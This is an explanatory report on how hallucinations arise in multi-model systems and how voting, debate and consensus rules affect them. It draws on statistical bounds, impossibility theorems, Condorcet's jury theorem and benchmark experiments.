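# Hallucination in systems of several language models: voting, debate and consensus

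## What hallucination is, and how models are combined

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a vast amount of text and then writes new text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its writing is usually fluent, whether or not it is true. A plausible statement by such a model that is false or unsupported is commonly called a hallucination, whether or not the model sounds confident. The word comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the resemblance to the human experience is limited.

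A popular remedy for hallucination is to ask several models, or one model several times, and combine the answers. The models may vote, or they may read one another's answers and debate them. Combining answers is meant to filter out mistakes, on the assumption that a mistake usually occurs in only one model or one attempt. That assumption is reasonable only for some kinds of mistakes.

### Abstention and luck

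A model that answers "I don't know" has abstained, which is neither hallucinating nor answering correctly. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that tend to draw out popular falsehoods, separates abstaining from being right by scoring each answer for both truthfulness and informativeness. "No comment" counts as truthful but not informative, so a model that gave that reply to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. A version of UnifiedQA with 60 million parameters gave true answers to 58% of the questions, matching the best result from GPT-3, a model almost three thousand times its size, but only 8% of its answers were both true and informative.

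Lucky guesses are harder to classify. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. A model that guesses like this will give the right date if someone asks often enough, but the process behind that answer is no better than the one behind the wrong dates. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts a true statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. Most measurements count any true answer as correct. This report does the same, mainly because checking an answer against a reference is far easier than tracing it through a training set.

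Asking a model the same question several times can still reveal that a correct answer was luck. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Someone who saw only the correct answer would think the model knew it.

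### Factuality and faithfulness

Researchers classify hallucinations in several overlapping ways, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlap as a sign that the field is still settling its terms. The most useful distinction for this report comes from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which classifies hallucinations by whether a statement should be checked against the world or against a text the model has been given. *HAD* (2025), which describes a family of hallucination detectors, covers both kinds by defining hallucination as output that looks credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the context.

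A factuality hallucination is a claim that either conflicts with established facts or cannot be checked against them. The claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone contradicts the record. Huang and colleagues give an example of an uncheckable claim, that the building of the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. There is no evidence that such an animal ever lived, so no reference work has an entry to check the claim against.

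A faithfulness hallucination is output that conflicts with the model's input or with itself. For example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. A model solving 2x + 3 = 11 contradicts itself if it correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. Huang and colleagues also include failures to follow instructions, such as answering a question that the user wanted translated.

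The two types of hallucination occur separately more often in groups of models than in a single model. When models read one another's answers, those answers become part of the supplied context, so a model that repeats another's false claim is faithful to its context but factually wrong.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", at Harvard in 2005. Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years are wrong, as the dissertation dates from 2001.

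The three answers also differ in title, year and university. At most one of the titles can be right, so a person who compares them knows, without looking anything up, that at least two are false. The comparison gives only a reason to abstain, because it does not supply the true title.

Many people are certain that they have seen a seahorse emoji, but none has ever existed (a formal proposal for one failed in 2018). heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that in 2025 GPT-5 also answered as though there were one, and that Claude did little better. Theia Vogel, a researcher quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, offers two possible explanations. The models may have picked up the belief from the many people in the training data who hold it, or people and models may both be generalising from the other sea animals that do have emoji. On either explanation,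 another model is likely to give the same wrong answer, and comparing the answers would then not reveal the error.

When two models accept the same false claim, neither flags the other's error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this false agreement. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar distinction for a single model. They use "confabulation" only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with something as irrelevant as the random seed. Resampling catches these answers, but not a falsehood that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time.

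A model trained to imitate human text will repeat such falsehoods if enough people have written them down. Lin and colleagues call these imitative falsehoods. When asked in their 2021 study what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that they may develop arthritis. The larger models in the study were generally less truthful, as one would expect if they were better at imitation.

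Today's models do reject many popular myths. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that four models, asked neutrally, endorsed between 8% and 24% of psychological myths, compared with 51% and 63% in two human samples. Models seem to do worse on autism. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) measured error rates of 42% to 49% for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, higher than the rate for people. Neither result shows how often the models fail on the *same* myths, which is what matters when they are combined.

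Different models sometimes invent the same details, as well as repeating the same folklore. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied names that models made up while writing code in the programming language Rust. It found that 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented items. Letter-counting errors are partly scattered and partly shared. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, where the right answer is 1. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. Because the wrong answers fall in such a small range, they will often coincide, and a vote could easily return a wrong number by a clear margin.

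Shared errors can also be technical. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on 198 graduate-level science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. The paper counts four of those six as genuine shared errors and traces each to a common convention or heuristic. In one, every model gave an energy as 1900 kJ per mole, while the reference answer gave the same quantity per gram, as 11.44 kJ.

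### Four arrangements

Ways of combining models differ in what each member sees and in what fixes the final answer.

The simplest method, called self-consistency, is to sample one model many times and pick the most frequent answer. A model's output usually involves some random choice, so the same question can produce different answers. Each attempt is given only the question. Most papers call this majority voting, but it is a plurality vote, since the winner may have less than half the votes. Counting is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one answer. Farquhar and colleagues group two answers when each logically implies the other, and a language model can check this. The grouping can still go wrong. In one of their examples, "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in separate groups, which made the model seem uncertain even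 though it was correct.

A vote among different models works in the same way, except that the answers come from models with different training. Both arrangements are ensembles, meaning that no member reads another's output. In the dissertation case the vote splits one to one to one, so the designer needs a rule for breaking ties or for abstaining. In the seahorse case GPT-5 and Claude would win the vote. The advantage over resampling is that models with different training may make different mistakes. However, Ding (2026) argues in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that different models can still agree because of a shared bias, a memorised heuristic or a preference for options in a certain list position.

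In a debate the members do read one another. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the standard procedure in 2023, and Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, set it out formally:

1. In round 0 each of *n* models sees the question and answers it alone.
2. In every later round each model sees the question again, together with all *n* answers from the previous round, its own included, and gives a new answer.
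3. The debate stops when the models reach consensus or after a fixed number of rounds, *T*.

If the models have not agreed by round *T*, a vote or a further model that reads the final positions typically decides the answer. The debaters may be different models or copies of a single one. In an example from *ReConcile* (2023), several copies of ChatGPT start with the same wrong answer and keep it to the end, because nothing they read gives them a reason to drop it. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding different models, the obvious response, will correct a shared misconception, because the training data of different models overlap so heavily.

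Layered systems end with an aggregator, a model that reads the members' proposals and writes the final answer. The best-known design is Mixture-of-Agents, from 2024. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) uses a version in which three proposers answer separately, three refiners each read all the proposals and write a new answer, and one aggregator reads the results along with the original question. Unlike a vote, which can only select from the members' answers, an aggregator can rewrite them. This lets it repair a bad proposal, but it can also combine parts of different answers into a claim that no member proposed.

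Designers can also restrict which conclusions the aggregator may accept. Jang and colleagues tested a panel in which three specialists answer in parallel and a moderator may adopt only conclusions that at least two of them reached independently. If followed exactly, this rule would exclude all three dissertation titles but allow the seahorse claim if two of the specialists made it.

Debate has a second meaning in AI safety. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method of oversight in which two models argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner. The judge may know less than the debaters, but the hope is that their attacks on each other's arguments will help the judge find the truth. Gorbett and colleagues list this method among the schemes in which models help to supervise other models. It raises its own questions about persuasion and the judge's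 competence. From here on, debate means only peers revising their answers in search of a common one.

### Three quantities

Claims that a group "hallucinates less" can rest on any of three measurements, which need not move together.

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of all questions that the system answers correctly. If *C* answers are correct, *W* are wrong and the system abstains *A* times, accuracy is C / (C + W + A). The share of wrong answers among those given is W / (C + W), which leaves out abstentions. Suppose a system can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and guesses at the other 40, getting five right. Its accuracy is 65%, and 35% of its answers are wrong. If it abstains on those 40 instead, its accuracy drops to 60%, but none of its answers is wrong. A test that awards one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise will rank the system higher when it guesses, and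 Kalai and colleagues observe that most of the prominent tests are scored this way.

The gap can be large. GPT-3's best score on TruthfulQA was 58% true answers, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, while 42% were informative and false. About two in three of its informative answers were therefore false. A group of models that abstains whenever its members disagree may likewise lose overall accuracy even as the answers it gives become more trustworthy. Farquhar and colleagues measure this trustworthiness directly by withholding answers to the questions on which a model's samples vary most in meaning and calculating accuracy on the rest.

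The last quantity is the share of false or unsupported claims in a system's written reasoning. Jang and colleagues measure it by splitting each rationale into single-fact claims and checking each one. For example, a clinical system might choose the right option on an exam question but state in its rationale that metformin is the first-line treatment for type 1 diabetes (it is first-line for type 2). The answer counts as correct in both accuracy and the error rate among answers given, but a doctor who reads the rationale still reads a false claim. A plurality vote over final answers does not filter out such claims, because it compares only the answers.

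## Do explanations of hallucination in one model extend to a group?

The best-developed explanation of hallucination is statistical, and it concerns a single model. Kalai and colleagues argue that learning to imitate text makes some false statements unavoidable, and that tests which count only right answers then reward models for guessing. Most of the mathematics also applies to a group of models with a decision rule, because the group also takes in a question and gives one answer. The exception is the premise that makes the errors unavoidable, which a single model meets after the first stage of its training but a group need not meet.

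### The bound for one model

The bound applies to base models, which developers produce by pretraining a language model to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer.

Kalai and colleagues derive their explanation of hallucination by comparing writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that a model's own probabilities can be used to judge statements, so a model that writes well must also judge well. But nothing in the sentence "Jago Pere's birthday is 21 August" reveals that it is false, so a model whose training data never gave the date has no way to tell. A model that cannot judge such statements reliably must also make errors when it writes them.

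To make this exact, they take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training distribution, *p*, contains only valid texts. The model gives each text a probability, and err is the total probability it gives to errors, which is the chance that a text it writes is false. The judging test is an even mix of valid texts drawn from *p* and errors picked at random from E. The model accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If *m* is the share of the test it misjudges in this way, then

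err ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term measures calibration in a weak sense. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and *p* assign to the texts above the threshold.

The factor of two comes from treating the two kinds of mistake separately. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to *m*. If the model rejects valid texts, *p* places some probability on texts below the threshold, and a calibrated model must place about as much on them in total. Each valid text below the threshold can take up at most 1/|E| of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

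Suppose the training distribution always gives the true birthday for a certain person, but the model's training data didn't include it, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 errors and two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know". Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the true one. It therefore misclassifies half the test. Since δ is zero, the bound implies an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

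Real training data contain many facts like this. Counting the facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many are missing. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who used one-off observations in a sample to estimate the chance of meeting something new. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts with no pattern behind them, a base model's error rate is at least the number of one-off facts divided by *N*, the number of training examples, minus three correction terms. These are δ, 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, the last of which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

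In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support this relationship. *Innovation* (2026) draws two separate consequences from an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, both of which depend on the model being calibrated. The first is that the model must hallucinate, and the second is that it does so at roughly the rate at which unseen facts come up.

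### Which premises a group meets

The inequality holds for any probability distribution over texts, regardless of how the network is designed or whether it predicts the next word, so it also applies to the final answers of a group. The result on one-off facts covers any algorithm that takes *N* training examples and produces a distribution over answers, including one that trains three models and combines them. *N* then counts every example that any member was trained on. Adding a member trained on the same data does not change the bound, but adding one trained on new data can lower it by supplying facts that the others lack.

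But a group may have a large δ, because nothing pushes the δ of a vote's output towards zero the way pretraining does for a base model. If a base model's δ were large, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold would improve its predictions of its training text, so pretraining tends to reduce δ.

Suppose a calibrated model gives one date a 20% probability for each unfamiliar person and spreads the other 80% evenly over the remaining dates. The most likely date is right one time in five. A single sample is wrong about 96% of the time, because the model often fails to pick the most likely date even when that date is right. A plurality vote over very many samples returns the most likely date almost every time, so it is wrong 80% of the time. The vote puts nearly all its probability on a date to which a calibrated system would give 20%, so δ is about 0.8 and the bound drops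 to roughly zero. The bound then no longer guarantees that errors will occur, but voting has reduced the error rate only from about 96% to 80%.

"Calibration" has more than one meaning. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a failure to match a given distribution from a failure of confidence to reflect correctness. The δ in the bound concerns the first. A system that abstains whenever it would be guessing departs sharply from its training distribution, so its δ is large, even though its confidence may track correctness very well.

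Post-training can also worsen calibration in a single model. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model but less so after reinforcement learning. For the chatbots that people combine, the bound therefore explains where the tendency to guess came from but sets no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know".

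### Three models and one birthday

Suppose a user asks three models for the birthday of someone none of them has any information about, and each independently picks one of 365 dates at random. If the group has to answer, it is wrong 364 times in 365, as often as one model alone. The voting rule makes no difference, because the guesses carry no information about the true date.

If the group answers only when all three models agree, it errs about once in 133,600 questions and abstains on almost all the rest. The first two models match once in 365 questions, and all three match once in 365² = 133,225, nearly always on a wrong date. If the group instead accepts any date that two of the three models give, it errs about once in 122 questions.

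Neither rule has added any knowledge. The unanimous group gives the right birthday about once in 48.6 million questions, compared with once in 365 for a single guesser. Abstention removed the errors, and a model that always declined would have removed them all. Comparing the models' answers does, however, provide a way to tell when to decline. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training data, so if asked for it, all three models would give the same date and the rule would accept it.

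Unanimity makes δ almost 1 because the group puts nearly all its probability on "I don't know", a reply that never appears in the training distribution in this example. The bound is then negative, so it rules nothing out.

The figure of one in 133,600 assumes that models guess independently and choose every date equally often, but real models favour some answers over others. One of the three dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday was 1 January, a natural default. If each model gave 1 January a tenth of the time, three of them would agree on it about once in a thousand questions, which is still rare but more than a hundred times as often as the first figure.

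### Falsehoods that members share

Requiring unanimity works much worse for questions about the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. If each of three models answers 95% of the time that it does, the group gives the false answer 86% of the time, even if the models' correct answers occur independently. With ten models, the figure is still 60%. The agreement also looks like confirmation to a user who does not know that the models share the mistake.

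The bound does not cover this case, because it assumes error-free training data to show that errors arise even then. Kalai and colleagues list falsehoods copied from the data as an additional cause, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but do not analyze them formally. They also note that post-training reduces some of these falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their theorem on one-off facts therefore mainly covers errors on which independent models would give different answers, which are the easiest for a group to catch.

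Members can also share a design limitation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from the previous two. Such a model might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of …" and "He lost it and was completely out of …", where the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind". It predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it gives the same probabilities in both sentences and must be wrong at least half the time on average. A vote among a thousand trigram models is no better, because every member treats the two sentences alike, and so does any rule that combines only their answers.

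A more recent case is letter counting, which is hard for models because they process text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K for DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, got around this by spelling the word letter by letter. A group can overcome a common limitation if at least one member lacks it and the decision rule lets that member's answer prevail. A plurality vote among one copy of R1 and two of DeepSeek-V3 would still be wrong whenever both V3 copies gave the same wrong count.

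### Why scoring rewards a forced vote

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when asked about facts it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this, because under right-or-wrong scoring any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

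On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Ranking the two by accuracy puts o4-mini first despite its higher error rate.

The argument applies unchanged to a group, because a grader who reads only the final answer gives it the same score however many models produced it. In the birthday example, the forced vote scores an average of 1/365 of a point per question and the unanimous group scores almost nothing, so a designer who tunes a system for accuracy will choose the forced vote. If each wrong answer loses a point, the forced vote averages about −0.99 and the unanimous group about zero. The incentive also affects the group through its members, because models that have learned to guess seldom abstain, and a vote counts their guesses along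 with the answers they know.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the question. If the deduction is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, for example, the deduction is three points.

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested this with what was effectively a group of two. They sampled a model twice on each SimpleQA question, then asked the same model whether the two responses were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first response. Otherwise it abstained. The shares of right and wrong answers below are calculated from their published scores for the test in which the questions did not mention the scoring.

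| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, agreement required | Wrong, agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Requiring agreement removed about two-thirds of the errors made by three of the models and a third of those made by Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so the models would score lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy. When the scoring included a stated penalty for errors, requiring agreement raised the scores of all four models.

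If the models had spread their guesses as evenly as in the birthday example, almost no errors would have passed the check. Instead, on 9% to 20% of the questions, either a model gave the same wrong answer twice or the check wrongly matched two different answers. Two different models might have disagreed more often.

In a version of the experiment without abstention, the model had to choose the better of its two responses. This raised accuracy by only one or two points. Comparing answers was a good way to detect likely errors, but it rarely helped the system find the right answer.

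Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, lets members of a group abstain from voting. Each member first answers a series of practice questions with two options and learns after each one whether it was right. This feedback improves its estimate of its own reliability, which stays fixed. It votes on the final question only if it is confident enough that it is right more than half the time. Karge proves an upper limit on the probability that such a group accepts a false statement. In simulations where half the members were right 75% of the time and the other half 35%, groups that filtered their voters did better than groups in which everyone voted. A very strict confidence threshold made results worse because even good members abstained.

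The limit is loose: for 50 members in that mixture, it allows a wrong verdict about four times in five even if the filter works perfectly, and the simulated groups did far better. A more serious weakness is that the proof assumes that members err independently. Karge leaves correlated errors and tests on actual language models to future work. The filter also uses a member's average reliability, so a model that is right about most things would keep its vote on the seahorse question, where it is wrong for the same reason as its peers.

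### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Some theorems make a stronger claim, that no model of any kind can avoid hallucinating. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) uses Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalization. The proof lists all the models, matches each with a different input, and defines the true answer to that input as something other than the model's output. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the construction keeps returning to each model with new inputs, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

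The proof works for any set of models that a program can list one by one, and Xu and colleagues extend the conclusion to all computable models. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, showing that there is a single definition of the acceptable answers under which every language model hallucinates.

This result also applies to groups, without a new proof. A program can run each of a finite number of models in turn, pass their answers around for a fixed number of rounds, and count the votes. That program is itself a computable model, so the theorem applies to it. This holds even if the models sample randomly, as long as the random seed counts as part of the input. A group with more members or more rounds of debate is still a computable model, so the theorem still applies.

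But the theorem implies very little about how often a group will be wrong. Infinitely many errors can still be a negligible share of all answers. A system that failed only on the 10th, 100th, 1,000th input and so on would make infinitely many errors, but only nine in its first billion answers. Suzuki and colleagues show that hallucinations can become statistically negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough.

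The "truth" in the proof is also a function constructed to defeat the models, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the argument needs such a function to exist outside the listed set. Nothing suggests that facts about birthdays or drug targets form such a function. Xu and colleagues also count any mismatch with the truth function as a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as one unless it is the designated answer. The database that Kalai and colleagues describe can therefore avoid hallucination in the usual sense without contradicting the theorem.

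Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, seems more relevant to groups because the theorem is about combining partial knowledge. Karpowicz models answering as an auction in which components compete for influence. Ideally, the answer would truthfully report the components' knowledge, show no more confidence than they supply, draw on every relevant component and be the best answer their knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the components' knowledge can do all of this when they contest a fact that they all hold.

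The components are parts of one model, such as attention heads and circuits. The main proof relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which concerns schemes that use payments to get people to reveal private information. A vote or debate among models normally involves no payments, so the proof does not apply to it as it stands.

Another version of the theorem, about components that report probabilities, would better fit a group that averages its members' forecasts. It applies when two components give different probabilities to the word that comes next. It relies on Jensen's inequality, which implies that under the usual scoring rules an average of differing forecasts scores better than the forecasts do on average. For example, suppose one model gives the true outcome 90% and another gives it 10%. Their penalties under logarithmic scoring are 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20, while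 the averaged forecast of 50% has a penalty of 0.69. The difference of 0.51 cannot be credited to either model alone.

Karpowicz treats such imbalances as a sign of confidence that the components did not supply. In a group, they can equally be the benefit of combining forecasts, as they are here. Karpowicz states that the theorem establishes excess confidence under a chosen way of accounting for each component's contribution, and that the resulting answer may still be true. The theorem therefore gives no error rate for a single model or a group.

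A result about the range of statements a model can produce is more useful for groups. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study a model that learns from random examples of valid statements and must produce new ones. The model is consistent if, given enough examples, it stops producing invalid statements. It has breadth if it eventually becomes able to produce every valid statement it has not yet seen. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown that a model can be consistent for any countable collection of candidate languages. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most such collections, a large class of models, including next-word predictors, cannot have both consistency and breadth.

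A group's decision rule affects the trade-off between breadth and avoiding errors. If the group must be unanimous, it can produce only statements that every member can produce. This excludes errors that some members would never make, but also truths that some members lack. If any member may answer for the group, the group can produce a wider range of true statements, along with every member's errors.

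The theorem also applies to groups that require unanimity. Its proof covers models for which a program can decide whether a given statement is among their possible outputs. If a program can do this for each member, it can do it for the unanimous group by checking the members one at a time. Kalavasis and colleagues exclude errors copied from training data, such as "The Earth is flat", from their definition of hallucination, so their theory also does not cover shared misconceptions.

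Kalavasis and colleagues show that a model can have both consistency and breadth if it is also given examples of invalid statements, labelled as invalid. They suggest that feedback in post-training can supply these examples. The theorem requires the labels to be correct, so it covers criticism from other models only when that criticism is correct. A critic that has learned only from the same valid examples has no independent way to label an unfamiliar birthday, and one that shares a misconception will label it as valid.

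## Voting when errors are independent

A vote among models that know nothing about a person's birthday is no better than a single guess. But if each model has some information, the group can be right more often than any of its members. In a 1785 essay on majority decisions, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this happens.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter picks the correct answer with the same probability, *p*, and the voters err independently, so learning that one is wrong does not change the chance that another is. The answer with more than half the votes wins. If *p* is above one half, the group's chance of being right rises toward certainty as it grows. If *p* is below one half, that chance falls as voters are added, so a single voter is more likely to be right than a larger group.

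If five voters are each right 60% of the time, exactly three of them are right in 34.6% of votes, exactly four in 25.9% and all five in 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. A group of 101 such voters is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a group of five is right 32% of the time and a group of 101 only about 2%.

### More than two answers

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with fewer than half the votes. Suppose again that five voters are each right 40% of the time. If all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the group is right 32% of the time, as before. If no two wrong votes ever match, two correct votes are enough to win, and the group is right 71% of the time when ties are broken at random.

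*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives a similar example with stored responses. Of 20 responses to a question, eight are correct, and a vote uses nine drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. How well a vote does therefore depends on how often the model's wrong answers coincide, as well as on its accuracy.

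Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a guarantee for this setting. Suppose that *N* voters draw their answers independently from the same distribution over *K* possible answers, and that the correct answer is the most likely one. Its margin, Δ, is its probability minus that of the most likely wrong answer. If *N* is greater than *K*/Δ², the vote returns the correct answer with a probability of at least

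1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²)

The proof starts by noting that the vote can go wrong only if the vote shares differ from the underlying probabilities by a total of at least Δ across all the answers. The term 1/√*N* allows for sampling noise, which shrinks as the group grows. Dividing the margin Δ by √*K* allows for the noise in the shares of *K* answers. The condition *N* > *K*/Δ² ensures that Δ/√*K* is larger than 1/√*N*. When it holds, the factor *N* makes the upper limit on the chance of failure fall roughly exponentially with the size of the group.

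The guarantee is of little use for small groups. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% and each of three wrong answers has 20%, then *K* is 4 and Δ is 0.2, so the theorem applies only to groups of more than 100. It guarantees a success rate of 63% for 400 voters. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a simpler bound, in which the chance of failure is at most (*K* − 1)exp(−*N*Δ²/2). This bound guarantees a success rate of 99.9% for 400 voters and 59% for 100, though 100 voters would actually succeed about 99% of the time.

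Choi and colleagues used five models in their main debate experiments, but neither bound guarantees anything for five voters with this margin. By direct calculation, such a group is right 51% of the time, compared with 40% for one voter. Choi and colleagues also derive a bound for groups of any size whose members are right more than half the time. For five voters who are each right 60% of the time, it guarantees only that the vote is right at least 10% of the time, while the true figure is 68%. The bounds are more useful for showing how the margin, the number of answers and the size of the group affect a vote than for predicting how a small panel will perform.

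The simpler bound applies to the most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. If a wrong answer is 20 percentage points more likely than any other, 400 votes will almost certainly select it, just as they would a correct answer with the same lead.

### Voting within one model

Self-consistency applies the same idea to repeated samples from a single model, which usually writes out its reasoning each time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

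For a given question, repeated samples from one model come close to meeting Condorcet's premise that errors are independent, because the model draws each sample separately from the same distribution. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this with five sessions of 256 attempts per question by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. After they accounted for each question's difficulty, the correlation between attempts in the same session was about 0.0007.

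The argument wrongly assumes that *p*, the chance that a sampled answer is right, is the same for every question. Consider two models that are each right 60% of the time on a test with two options per question. If the first has a 60% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote over enough samples will bring its score close to perfect. If the second always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, voting will leave its score at 60%, however many samples are taken.

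Real models fall between these extremes. As the number of samples grows, the winning answer becomes the one the model gives most often, so voting accuracy on a test approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. In logs of 10,000 samples per GSM8K question, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 77% of attempts right. Voting levelled off at 87%, although practically every question had at least one correct attempt. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct got about 27% of attempts right. Voting reached 45% after about 64 samples and then hardly improved, while the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose to 88%.

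The second model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. Therefore, more than half of the problems that voting solved were ones the model usually got wrong, but its errors were scattered enough for the correct answer to win. This is the best evidence that scattered errors matter in practice, not just in worked examples.

More votes can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on many individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 samples raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34% to 37% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27% to 31%. Yet compared with a single sample, it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. On those questions the most common answer was usually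 wrong, and voting was more likely than a single sample to select it.

A better way of choosing among the responses would recover some of these losses, but often none of the responses is correct. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition maths questions to three open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the 16 responses included the correct answer in only 43% of cases.

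Ma and Zhang then looked for evidence to justify overruling the vote. Eight more responses from the same model rarely agreed on an answer different from the vote's. Programs the model wrote to solve the problem were more useful. When at least six of eight programs gave the same answer and it differed from the vote's, switching to it corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Running a program can produce an answer that the model would not reach by writing out its reasoning again.

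Reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off and nothing else changed. On MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons, across five tests and two model sizes. But it also cut the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14%. These effects roughly cancelled out, and voting over eight samples on MATH-500 removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

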